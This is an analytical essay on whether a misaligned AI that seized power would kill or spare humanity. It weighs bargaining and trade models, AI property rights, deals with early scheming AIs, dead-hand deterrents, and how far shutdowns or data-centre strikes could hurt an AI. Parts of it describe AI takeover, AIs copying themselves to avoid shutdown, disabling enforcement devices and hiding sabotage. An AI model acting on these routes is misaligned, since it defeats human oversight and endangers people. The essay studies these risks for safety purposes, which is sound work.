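A weak AI gains little by killing people because it would probably lose the war that followed, and a very strong AI gains little because it is already safe. Suppose, for illustration, that killing most people would raise a weak AI's chance of winning from 1% to 2%, a middling AI's from 60% to 90%, and a very strong AI's by less than a billionth. The weak AI would do better to obey or bargain. Even a slight reason to spare people could outweigh the very strong AI's gain. The middling AI would give up 30 percentage points of its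 chance of winning by sparing people, so it has the most to gain from killing them.

An AI that kills for its own safety may therefore be most dangerous to people when it is moderately powerful. Soares would place the danger at a higher level of power, because he thinks a superintelligence would still have to fear the next one that people built. Christiano's and Shulman's estimates seem more plausible for an AI that already controls the world's chips and factories, although such an AI might still kill people as a by-product of its expansion.

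The peak would fall within the middle range of AI abilities that Goldstein studies, and so within the bargaining window. During that period, increasing people's power to hurt the AI would make them safer only if the AI also believed people would leave it alone when it kept the peace.

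## The view that sparing humanity does not depend on human strength

Barnett thinks people would be safer if an AI were very strong. He argues that an AI that could easily kill everyone would have almost no reason to, because people would no longer threaten its position. Jeff Bezos does not need to rob a minimum-wage worker to stay powerful. Likewise, AIs that worked far better than people could get rich by selling their labour, without the expense of a war.

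Under the rule, an AI spares people if v + d is greater than c + h. If people are completely weak, d and h are both zero, so the AI spares them only if it values their survival for other reasons (v) more than what it would give up by sparing them (c). Barnett's argument removes a reason to kill people but gives no reason to keep them alive. An AI that wanted the steel in a city's buildings could take it even if it did not see the inhabitants as a threat.

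### The cost of sparing people

In his comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guesses that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Most of the gain would come from avoiding the delay caused by keeping the Earth livable. Like Greenblatt, he puts that delay at roughly a month, but he suggests it would be only hours or days if AI progress were as fast as MIRI tends to expect.

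The resources needed to spare people also depend on what counts as sparing them. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates that it would take less than a billionth of the AIs' eventual resources, which is probably enough for even the most demanding option, preserving the Earth's environment. Keeping people in shelters would take less, and scanning their brains and running them as software might take only about a trillionth.

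These numbers are so small because the universe is so large. David Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, cites calculations by the philosopher Toby Ord. As the universe expands, each year of delay puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach, or one part in five billion of what an expanding civilisation could get. A month's delay would lose a quarter of a galaxy, or one part in 60 billion. If alien civilisations were expanding towards us, a year's delay would lose more, but Matolcsi thinks still at most one part in 100 million.

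A quarter of a galaxy is still tens of billions of stars, and an AI might not consider that a small loss. One reader of Greenblatt's notes imagines an AI that loses one unit of value for each person it kills and gains 1,000 units for each star it uses. To this AI, killing eight billion people is as bad as losing eight million stars. The reader thinks it would slow its expansion to spare humanity. But on Ord's figures, assuming about 100 billion stars in a galaxy, it would accept a delay of only about 14 minutes.

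An AI that set aside a fixed share of its resources for minor aims, as some people give a small percentage of their income to charity, would easily accept a month's delay. The argument that an AI would spare humanity because doing so takes relatively few resources therefore assumes the AI will give up a tiny share of what it has, however many stars that share contains. An AI that mildly prefers a world with people in it, but would trade them for a few more galaxies, would not spare them.

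Greenblatt accepts that even the right kind of small preference could fail to save people. An impatient AI might refuse even a month's delay, although such an AI would also have less reason to take over and more reason to accept a human offer. An AI might also never get round to saving people, just as human organisations are bad at acting on very low priorities that need very few resources but have little to do with their other work.

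Competition between AIs seems a more serious problem. Suppose two AIs start with equal industry and each doubles it every month. If one pauses for a month to build shelters, it ends up with a third of their combined industry instead of half, although the two together lose almost nothing in the long run. They could avoid this by agreeing to pause together, so the danger comes from AIs that can't make such an agreement or can't trust one another to keep it.

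### Caring a little

Christiano argues that an AI might well care about people enough to spare them if doing so took only a tiny fraction of its resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he thinks most societies would spend far more than that on protecting the environment, helping aliens, or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects an AI's preferences to be messy too, with room for some concern for the civilisation that created it. He could imagine being persuaded that the chance of such concern is only 50%, but not that it is 10%. However, an AI could instead have a slight dislike of people, which would be just as decisive.

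Soares replied that he finds it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans. He doubts this would save them, because the AI might prefer a replacement. If people who want to preserve nature had the power, they might change it deeply to stop wild animals from suffering. An AI might similarly redesign humanity to suit its other preferences and preserve that version, which Soares counts as killing people.

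He and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, develop this objection in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website of their book, If Anyone Builds It. They imagine an AI that devotes a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish until someone wished for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or count nearly all living things as people and build a paradise for nematode worms. They also doubt that an AI would learn such a preference from its training text, because coming to care about all sorts of things one encounters may be peculiar to a species with peer pressure and a tribal past.

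In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares argues that human kindness involves many details, and that if a very different mind filled them in its own way, the result would probably be far from anything people would recognise as kindness. Kind behaviour from today's AIs doesn't show that a much more capable AI would be kind, because the more capable AI would have many more ways to satisfy its preferences.

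This objection is stronger against hopes for a good future than against hopes of survival, since people would still be alive in several of the examples. But the two sides are closer than they seem, because Greenblatt also counts it as death if an AI changes someone into a very different person without their informed consent. They disagree about whether an AI that cared slightly about people would care about them as they are now.

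Another reader of Soares's post suggests a simpler motive that might lead an AI to spare humanity. An AI trained on human culture could learn to respect the boundaries of other beings. It would leave existing humans alone, though it would not want to create humans if there were none. It would not need to work out what people really want, so it would have fewer ways to go wrong. Nobody knows how likely training is to produce this motive, or whether it would last as the AI became more capable.

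### Payment from elsewhere

An AI with no concern for people might still keep them alive if it expected something in return. For example, it might one day meet aliens who would reward it for letting humans survive. Acausal trade extends this idea to parties who can never meet or communicate. Each does something the other wants because it predicts that the other will do the same. Matolcsi describes a version that uses simulations. Suppose a civilisation like ours succeeds in building AI that shares its goals, and goes on to control much of its universe. It could simulate many misaligned AIs that had just taken over, and give ten real planets to each one that left its humans alive. A misaligned AI that couldn't tell whether it was in such a simulation would give up one planet by sparing humans, in exchange for a good chance of getting ten.

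A commenter objects to Matolcsi that running more simulations might not help, because an AI that won could run simulations of its own. The commenter argues that how much humans must offer depends on how likely they were to win. Suppose an AI would have to give up a billionth of its resources to spare people. If humanity had a 10% chance of staying in control, the humans who succeeded would have to offer at least nine billionths of their resources. With a one-in-a-million chance, they would have to offer about a thousandth, and with a one-in-a-billion chance, everything.

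Soares thinks the odds could be much worse than that. He estimates that if humanity's success depended on 75 coin-flips all going the right way, the humans who succeeded would struggle to buy even one star for those who failed. They would also have many other doomed populations to rescue, and other parties might offer the AI more. He finds it more plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens.

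A reward from more fortunate humans could therefore protect people who had no strength left, but its size would depend on the chance humanity once had of keeping control. A reward from aliens would depend on whether aliens exist, whether they care about humans, and whether the AI expects to meet them, but not on human strength at all.

### Estimates of how many people would die

Greenblatt thinks that if misaligned AIs took over, there is about an 85% chance that they would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, whether from their own preferences or from outside payment. He puts the chance that impatience, competition or irrationality would defeat a small motive at about 20%. Together, these estimates give roughly a 70% chance that the motive exists and is enough to keep people alive (0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68).

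He then lowers the 20% to 15%, because there is perhaps a 30% chance that the AIs would give more than a thousandth of their resources to keep people alive, which would probably overcome these obstacles. He also adjusts for the possibility that the AIs might not want to expand their industry quickly, and estimates a 25% chance that industrial expansion would kill a large fraction of people. The table adds his estimates for the other causes of death.

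| Cause of death | Chance that it kills everyone | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people in expectation |
| An active wish to kill or alter people | 4% | 8% chance that it kills many people |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | 5% | About 25% of people in expectation |

If these causes are independent, the chance that at least one of them kills everyone is 1 − (0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95), or about 22%. Greenblatt's own total is about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die. The expected share of humanity killed is therefore 0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35) = 0.51, or about half.

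The result depends heavily on the 85%. The reader who imagined the AI with 1,000 units per star put the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10–15%, mostly because of possible dealings with aliens. If 15% replaced 85% and Greenblatt's other figures stayed the same, a small motive would exist and be enough only about 13% of the time. Industrial expansion would then kill most people in nearly nine takeovers out of ten. In a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Greenblatt himself first gave a 50% chance that AIs would kill more than 99% of people after a takeover, and later lowered it to about 20%.

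John Clark Levin, responding to Greenblatt in 2026, estimates that a takeover would kill about 89% of people in expectation. He expects either few deaths or near-total extinction, partly because people would fight back. If they saw that the oceans were about to boil, they would resist desperately, and either they would stop the AI or it would exterminate them to end the threat. He argues that industry could kill billions by accident while others survived only if the AI cared enough to disarm people without killing them but too little to prevent billions of deaths.

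Levin also points out that hospitals, power grids and armies keep deaths down until they collapse, after which deaths can rise suddenly. He compares an AI takeover to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, although about half of those with any deaths kill everyone on board. He doubts that a rogue AI would calculate its interests carefully. When today's AIs defy people, he says, they have usually lapsed into something like a delusion or a malicious persona, so a future AI might kill everyone even if doing so greatly harmed its own interests.

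His point about resistance is a real problem for the argument that sparing humanity would take few resources, which treats people as passive while industry grows around them. The point is strongest if people can see what is coming and can still fight. An AI that had already disarmed them could move them into shelters first. The airliner comparison is weaker, because a crash subjects everyone in the cabin to much the same forces, while an AI could choose whom to attack.

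Levin's expected death rate of 89% also depends on what he counts as a takeover. He gives a 29% chance that superintelligence kills everyone or leaves only a tiny captive remnant, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. The rate comes to 89% only if none of the cases in the 63% is a takeover. The other two outcomes have a combined probability of 37%. If the 8% cases kill half of humanity on average, the expected death rate is (29 + 4)/37, or 89%.

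But an AI might take power while killing almost nobody. If a third of Levin's low-death cases were such takeovers, the expected death rate would fall to (29 + 4)/58, or 57%, which is close to Greenblatt's estimate. So Levin and Greenblatt may disagree more about how often AI could take over without killing many people than about how often it would kill most people.

### Thompson's cases without punishment

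An AI that cared even slightly about people could spare them even if they had no power. Thompson gives other reasons for an AI to hold back, which apply even when humans can no longer punish it as they do in his sanction game. But in each case the AI wants something people produce, so people still have leverage because they can withhold it.

Suppose several equally strong AIs each control a territory, and people can move between them. An AI could steal all the zinc that local people produce, but they would then move some of their production to a rival that took less. If it skims off only part of the zinc, they stay. Thompson shows that a patient AI would skim. For illustration, let stealing everything gain the AI 10 units in the first period but only 2 in each later period, because people have left. Skimming gains it 6 units every period. The AI does better by skimming if its discount factor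 is at least:

(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = 0.5

The same calculation applies to a single AI that nobody can escape. If it takes everything people have, they have no reason to produce much, so it can take less later. Thompson borrows this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a lasting hold on a territory does better to tax its people than to plunder them. An AI has no natural lifespan, so Thompson expects it to be patient enough to do the same. It might even limit its own power to tax to encourage production. Thompson accepts that survival on these terms could still be slavery, but says a patient AI would keep its slaves fed, healthy and educated if that made them produce more.

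Thompson's bleakest case is an AI that has only one chance to take from people and no interest in what happens to them later. People can protect themselves by producing only enough to live on, which leaves almost nothing to steal. If the AI wants more, it has to pay in advance. Thompson adapts this from Peter Leeson's model of banditry in west central Africa shortly before colonial rule. Suppose the AI would gain 5 units from the trade and 4 from ignoring people and using its effort elsewhere. Because the goods arrive later, it pays in advance if its discount factor is at least 4/5.

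All these arguments fail once machines can replace human output. In the single-ruler example, suppose machines let the AI earn 7 units per period from the territory after it has taken everything from the people there. To hold back, the AI would then need a discount factor of at least (10 − 6)/(10 − 7), or about 1.33. A discount factor cannot exceed 1, so no amount of patience would be enough. Rival AIs with similar machines would have no use for refugees either, and if they were racing to expand, they might be unwilling to lose even a month making room for them.

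Trade on credit would end the same way. If machines raised the AI's gain from ignoring people from 4 units to 6, it would never give them 5 units' worth of attention. In Thompson's model, it would leave them alone to live at subsistence level. But the model assumes that the AI wants only what people produce. Although an AI can't steal zinc that nobody has mined, it can take the land that contains the ore.

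Thompson argues that human labour could stay useful even if an AI were better at everything, because the AI's computing power might be more valuable when used on harder problems. Soares expects that usefulness to last only until the AI can turn the atoms in people's bodies into a better trading partner. Horses did useful work until cars replaced them, and then their numbers fell sharply. The remaining horses are kept because some people like having them around.

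Thompson also considers a self-sufficient AI, which would have little reason to steal from people but might harm them as a side effect of its work, for instance through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to do less harm, and that they would be willing to pay more to prevent greater harm. But this works only if people have something the AI wants and cannot simply take.

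## The view that leverage can be turned into lasting protection

Among humans, the law is usually what stops the strong from taking what the weak own. A frail millionaire couldn't fight off a burglar, but she keeps her money because courts and police protect it. Some writers think humans could protect themselves from AIs in a similar way, by using their present strength to build laws and agreements that the AIs would later find worth keeping.

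Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) explains why it could help to make such agreements early. It imagines a contest between the United States and China in which each has an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units of resources or with 1. If each country cares mainly about the order of magnitude of what it gets, it values this gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, so both would much rather settle for 5,000 each. But a country with more than about a 92% chance of winning would refuse an equal split. The same reasoning could apply to humans and AIs, provided the AI also values its first resources far more than its last. An AI that valued every unit equally would settle only to avoid losses from conflict.

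### Patel's case for keeping AIs within human law

In *Give AIs a stake in the future*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AIs to outcompete humans economically. People would then live on their investments and on government payments funded by taxing AIs, so their future would depend on today's property rights and tax laws surviving. He thinks it is naive to rely on every AI loving humanity enough to hand over its wealth, and compares this to Peru trying to make a deal with China by getting each Chinese leader to fall in love with Peru.

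Patel's alternative relies on what humans own now, including the compute, capital and physical labour that early AIs would still lack. AIs could build their own civilisation in the desert, but they would grow faster by leasing car factories and buying electricity from humans. AIs that traded within human law would therefore outcompete those that left.

Patel compares the result to workers supporting pensioners. An American with a six-figure salary gives roughly 20% of it to old people, mostly strangers, because paying is easier than emigrating or becoming an outlaw. At a tax rate of 99%, many would leave. He therefore wants the rules for AIs to be light enough that staying is better for them than leaving.

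Humans can impose heavier rules on AIs when the AIs gain more by staying in the human economy. Suppose AI firms in that economy would double in size every year without tax, and a tax takes a fifth of that growth. The firms still grow by 80% a year, faster than any outsiders that expand by less than that. Once outsiders have their own factories and can expand by 90% a year, the taxed firms fall behind. Patel's argument is therefore strongest at the start of a handover, when humans own nearly everything AIs need.

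### Salib and Goldstein's game

Goldstein developed his proposal to give AIs property rights with Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) begins with current law, under which an AI is its developer's property. A developer that finds its AI is misaligned will want to shut it down or retrain it, and the AI will want to prevent this. Each side can either attack, by trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals.

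| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AI either way, and the same is true for humans, so both attack and get 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000 each by ignoring each other. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. Threatening the AI with punishment would change nothing, because it already expects humans to shut it down.

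A legal right not to be deleted might help, but Salib and Goldstein find it fragile. Humans would still make the AI work for them, while treating it well enough that it preferred obeying to fighting. The AI would need a payoff of at least 1,000 to obey. Humans would need at least 3,000, or they would do better to leave the AI alone, and it would then attack them. If a one-sided attack yielded 3,999 instead of 5,000, the total would be too small to cover both minimums. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, since honouring it would leave them with less.

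A contract in which both sides promised not to attack would fail, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein rely on ordinary trade instead. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing power. Without enforceable contracts, each side would get a payoff of 3 from an honest exchange but 5 from taking the goods and giving nothing in return, so neither would risk trading and each would be left with 1. If a court makes cheats pay compensation, cheating yields only 2 and honesty becomes the better choice. The AI also needs property rights, so that it can keep what it earns, and the right to sue anyone who damages it.

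A single trade is worth far less to the AI than a successful attack, but trades can be repeated. After 1,667 trades worth 3 each, the AI has gained 5,001, slightly more than the 5,000 it would get from attacking a peaceful humanity.

This calculation leaves out impatience. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed, but no number would be enough for a sufficiently impatient AI. With a discount factor of γ per exchange, endless trade is worth 3/(1−γ), which exceeds 5,000 only if γ is above 0.9994. If there were one exchange a day, an AI that discounted the future by more than about 20% a year would attack. More frequent or more valuable trade would make peace easier.

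The model also fixes the attacker's total at 5,000, however much it has already earned. If an attacker could keep its earlier earnings, only future trade would give it a reason not to attack. An AI that expected just 1,000 more exchanges would gain 3,000 by trading and 5,000 by attacking, so it would attack even after a century of honest trade.

Even when trade is worth more than attacking, each side does better to attack if it expects the other to attack. Suppose the AI expects trade to be worth V in total and thinks humans will trade with probability q. Trading is worth qV, and attacking is worth 5,000q + 1,000(1−q). The AI trades only if q is above 1,000/(V−4,000).

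| Exchanges expected | Value of trade (V) | How sure the AI must be that humans will trade |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 5,000 | 15,000 | 9% |

Barely profitable trade would therefore give little protection to parties that distrust each other. Salib and Goldstein would grant AIs rights before they become dangerous. Humans could still force AIs to work for nothing at that point, so choosing to pay them would be a believable sign that humans meant to keep trading.

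They also cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But neither group could replace the other with machines.

### How rights could fail

Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument, like Goldstein's bargaining model, does not cover an AI so powerful that it could attack with almost no losses and would gain nothing from trade. Trade could also stop being worthwhile for other reasons before an AI became that powerful. If a shortage of energy limited what the AI could do, it might take the world's energy supply and let people starve, since people need energy too.

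Rights could also make a later war worse. An AI might keep the peace while it was moderately strong, spend its earnings on becoming stronger, and attack once humans had no chance of winning. To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight. They would also deny AIs the right to privacy and the right to copy themselves freely. Owning property would make such rules easier to enforce, because courts could fine an AI that had money to lose.

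They conclude that rights are still much more likely to reduce the danger than to increase it, because war is almost certain in their model without rights. That conclusion depends on their use of the prisoner's dilemma, which they chose partly because it is the hardest case to solve. If an AI would have kept the peace without rights, granting them might only help it become dangerous. The restrictions would also have to hold against an AI that was becoming better at evading them.

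### Deals with early misaligned AIs

Humans could also make deals while they are clearly stronger. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) concerns AIs that secretly work against their developers but have less than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Developers will soon replace them with more capable systems, which might take over. Developers would make the deals to get an early AI's help against its successors.

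Humans would ask the AI to:

- demonstrate that it is misaligned
- stop sabotaging safety research
- report security flaws
- reveal any signals that AIs use to collude
- make no attempt to take over the company.

In return, the company would give money to a foundation whose trustees represented the AI's interests. The AI could eventually spend the money on anything harmless, such as a favourite cause or computing power for its own projects.

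An early AI has poor alternatives to a deal with humans. It could help a successor take over, but the successor might have different goals and might not reward it. The AI also can't negotiate with a successor that doesn't exist yet, as it can with humans. Suppose the AI has a 1% chance of controlling everything and values each unit of resources equally. If humans offer it 3% of future resources and it thinks it has an even chance of receiving them, the offer is worth 1.5% to it, which is better than fighting. On the same terms, an AI with a 30% chance of control would want more than 60%, so humans have enough resources to make far more deals with weak AIs than with strong ones.

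Humans could check some of the AI's help immediately, for example by testing a security flaw it had reported. They might not discover hidden sabotage until years later, when they had better tools for examining its motives. Redwood Research therefore suggests keeping records, investing most of the AI's payment and paying it out after a later investigation. That would give the AI a stake in humans remaining in control. It would not work for an AI that wanted its reward immediately.

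The AI has more reason to doubt humans. It may forget the negotiation, while they keep whatever it revealed. Once it has confessed, the company could retrain it and pay nothing. The foundation helps because the AI would not have to rely on the company alone. Redwood Research also thinks companies should build a record of keeping small promises. A company that expected to need help from later AIs would have a practical reason to pay the earlier ones.

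In Transformer's 2026 article *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, Alexa Pan of Redwood Research says that AIs will be wary of such deals because developers have a particular incentive to trick them into revealing misalignment. Researchers often put AIs in fictional situations to see how they behave, so an AI might mistake a real offer for another test. Lukas Finnveden, also of Redwood Research, and two colleagues propose that companies attach an "honest" tag to genuine offers and never misuse it. Salib points out that an AI that confesses may lose its chance to be deployed and pursue its goals, so even an honest deal could be bad for it.

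Transformer also describes an experiment by Greenblatt and Kyle Fish, who leads AI welfare work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They gave Claude 3 Opus a chance to object openly to tasks it disliked, instead of lying to the experimenters, and offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. It took the deal more than 75% of the time, and they paid the $4,000. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than offering to take its objections to Fish. For this model, the payment seems to have added little or nothing to the effect of having an alternative to deception.

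Paying an AI $5,000 for each piece of evidence of its past scheming might even encourage it to scheme so that it has evidence to sell. It is also unclear whether a promise Claude made in one conversation would bind it in millions of others. Redwood Research suggests training the model on documents about the deal so that it remembers the terms.

Deals of this kind protect humans by helping them stay in control, so humans would still be the stronger side when the promised compensation was due. They do not show how to make a stronger AI keep its word.

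### Devices that punish a broken promise

One possible answer is a device that automatically hurts whoever breaks the agreement. Salib and Goldstein suggest a "dead hand" that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if an AI seized power. Losing that production might hurt the AI severely but people only modestly, since most everyday computing runs on other hardware.

The device would not have to be certain to work. Suppose an AI could gain 2% more resources by breaking the agreement, and the device, if it worked, would destroy 10% of the AI's resources. The AI would keep the agreement as long as it thought the device had more than a 20% chance of working.

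Forethought discusses subtler devices for enforcing an agreement between the United States and China. Each country could let AI systems damage its own assets if it broke the agreement, with a small penalty for a small breach. It could also have the systems retaliate against the other country even when retaliation no longer served any purpose. But each country would need to confirm that the other's device worked as described, which would be hard. It would be even harder for humans dealing with a more capable AI, which might understand the device better than they did.

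A stronger AI would have good reason to disable the device. In the example above, cutting the device's chance of working from 90% to 15% would make breaking the agreement worthwhile for the AI. Even an AI that meant to keep its word might want the device gone, because it could be punished anyway after a false alarm.

Humans could treat tampering as a breach, but only if they noticed it in time. Salib and Goldstein accept that a sufficiently powerful AI might act too fast for humans even to destroy their own resources. The threat to chip production would also stop working if the AI built factories the device could not reach. Such a device could prolong humans' leverage, but they would need some other protection once the AI could disarm it.

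### Law without a human enforcer

Critics say that legal rights have the same weakness, because law binds the strong only while someone can enforce it. A reader of Patel's essay argues that a state would keep taxing AIs for people's benefit only if humans kept great influence over it. The reader writes that cases in which a group lost all its economic power but kept its political power "seem rare or nonexistent", pointing to the European aristocracy.

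Patel is encouraged that American institutions designed in the 18th century can still govern Apple. The reader replies that workers have received a roughly constant share of national income for more than a century, so governments have continued to need people. If AIs produced nearly everything, governments would need AIs instead. An AI could then challenge payments to humans in court, or persuade people to give up control, without having to rebel or leave.

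The comparison with pensioners has a similar problem. Pensioners vote, and the workers who support them expect to grow old themselves. Humans would have votes at first too, but no AI would expect to become human.

AIs might still want to keep the law for their own sake. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive argues that property is secure because everyone expects everyone else to respect it. If AIs took property from humans who no longer worked, they would weaken the rules that protected their own property. The economist Robin Hanson makes a similar argument on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He compares humans in a world of far more capable robots to people choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mainly need the country's inhabitants to respect their property.

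AIs' own need for law could protect a modest human share of wealth much more easily than a large one. Suppose humans own a share s of all wealth, and AIs would divide it in proportion to what each already owns. Taking the human share would multiply each AI's wealth by 1/(1−s). If doing so also gave each AI an added probability x of losing everything to other AIs, it would lower each AI's expected wealth only if x were greater than s. This added risk would have to exceed 10 percentage points to protect a 10% share, but only 0.1 percentage points to protect a 0.1% share.

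This protection requires several AIs that have separate interests and fear one another. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from If Anyone Builds It, suggests that a single AI might dominate the rest, or that several might merge or build one successor to serve all their goals. They would then not need property law among themselves. *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), a lecture at the University of Oxford, raises another doubt. People need general rules partly because they are biased, can process only limited information and struggle to coordinate in large numbers. AIs without these limits would have less reason to value the rule of law.

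AIs that needed law could still keep it among themselves and exclude humans, as Europeans excluded the American Indians in Hume's example. In the calculation above, x would be close to zero if every AI understood that only humans would lose their property.

In *Chalmers Reply #2*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson proposes that humans and AIs use the same or similar institutions to keep the peace within each group and between them. He also wants people to put less emphasis on the difference between the two groups. If the same courts and ownership records protected both, AIs would find it harder to take human property without making their own less secure. But this protection would last only if AIs continued to need those courts and records and couldn't easily replace them with ones that excluded humans.

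## How much damage humans could do, and whether they would

Humans can win laws, payments or guarantees from an AI only while they can make it lose something. Nobody has measured how much damage they could do, but attacks and accidents at data centres in 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how long it would last. People could probably hurt an AI badly if it depended on a few large sites, but much less if it had copies and spare computing power elsewhere. The measures that would hurt an AI most would also hurt people most, so an AI might doubt that anyone would use them.

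### Switching off a model

A developer could probably act fastest, because it controls the software and can withdraw a model without waiting for a court or a government. It might need only minutes or hours to stop every copy it knows about. Early in a handover, the main losses would be the company's revenue and the work customers were doing with the model.

Shutting down an AI is harder than unplugging a computer. Models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, as Vox points out, and an AI trying to avoid shutdown would probably copy itself to any other servers it could reach. Developers also use data centres that belong to other companies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the Colossus 1 site and Anthropic as its user. Either company could presumably stop a model there, but not copies on machines it didn't know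 about. No developer can recall a model once it has published the weights, the numbers that training produces.

Deciding to shut down an AI might take longer than shutting it down. A developer that switched off its best model would lose customers to rivals that kept theirs running, and the first signs of trouble might look like an ordinary fault.

### Closing data centres

A government can act against several developers at once by ordering data centres to close or having their electricity cut. The biggest sites are hard to hide, and Epoch AI finds them with satellite images and building permits. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest in November 2026 was the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, whose computers could draw about 1,037 megawatts, followed by Colossus 2 at about 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene at about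 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI expects about a fifth of its estimates to be wrong by more than a factor of 1.4, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and Microsoft's site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. As data centers grow, an order to close one could shut down more computing capacity.

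But Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* estimates that its records covered only 26% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of March 2026. Epoch AI looked for the largest sites first, so much of the rest is probably in smaller ones, which are harder to find. Most of the listed sites are in the United States, but some are not, so no government could close them all alone. Even if they all closed, about three quarters of the world's AI compute would keep running.

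As a rough estimate, if the world's AI compute doubles every year, losing a share x of it sets the total back by log₂(1/(1−x)) years.

| Share of AI compute lost | Setback if compute doubles every year |
|---|---|
| 6% | About 1 month |
| 26% | About 5 months |
| 50% | 1 year |
| 90% | 3.3 years |

The setback would shrink over time if chip factories kept working at their old pace, because new chips would make up for the lost ones. Even so, losing 6% of its compute (the top row) would delay an AI by about a month, which is also Redwood Research's estimate of the delay from sparing people. People's power to take away that much compute might therefore be enough to make sparing them worthwhile. This holds only if the AI's expansion depends on compute, it cannot prevent the loss, and it expects to keep its compute when it leaves people alone.

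An early misaligned AI might run only on its developer's machines, in which case closing a few sites could take away nearly all its computing power. Closing the largest sites would do more to stop an AI from training a successor than to stop it from running, since large sites make it easier to train more capable models.

The damage to people depends on what else the data centres do. On 26 September 2025, a fire at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon disrupted 709 public systems. The government did not finish restoring them until 30 December, 95 days later, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days*. Machines should recover much faster from an orderly power cut than from a fire. But Daejeon was a single site, and recovery took that long even in a rich country that badly wanted it back.

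### Destroying compute

Armed forces can wreck a data centre in minutes, and the damage can last far longer than a closure. In early March 2026, during the Iran war, Iranian drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Another drone landed near a third site in Bahrain and damaged it, Fortune (2026) reported. AWS described structural damage, power loss, and water damage from firefighting.

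AWS's outlook for the repairs worsened over time. It first expected a "prolonged" recovery, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). By 30 April it expected to need several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026). In mid-September, about six months after the strikes, AWS said it could not restore data held only in one of its three UAE zones. Its Bahrain region was effectively offline and it was still replacing equipment, according to Haranas's *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026).

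Building a new site might take longer still. The largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, but that is in peacetime, when builders can get chips and electrical equipment.

Most of Amazon's customers, however, had already moved to other regions by restoring backups or copying whatever data they could still reach. An AI could do the same, since one surviving copy of its weights would be enough to restart it on other machines. It could not copy the chips, so strikes like these could deprive it of computing power for months or years, but they would kill it only if they destroyed every copy of its weights. The strikes might not slow a rich owner much. Amazon plans to invest $220 billion in 2026, mostly in new infrastructure, and an AI that controlled such a company could build data centers faster than people could destroy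 them.

States can also make their sites harder to attack. The UAE is considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. A government would build them to protect against foreign drones, but they would protect a misaligned AI just as well. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they attacked Amazon because it supported the American military. Armies will defend data centres as they come to rely on them, so anyone who wants to destroy an AI in another country may have to fight that country first.

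### An AI that has spread around the world

Striking individual sites might achieve little against an AI that had copied itself to machines in many countries. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice. He imagines an AI that can survive without human maintainers and is about to cause a catastrophe. He leaves out strikes on power stations and data centres because he doubts that anyone could carry them out worldwide.

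The most violent option Vermeer considers is detonating nuclear weapons in space to produce electromagnetic pulses that would damage electronics on the ground. A single country might be able to do this quickly and on a huge scale, but ordinary building materials weaken the pulse, and nobody can know how much damage it would do without trying it. He roughly estimates that covering even a tenth of the Earth's land with a strong pulse would take about 150 detonations. Other nuclear powers might mistake them for a first strike and retaliate.

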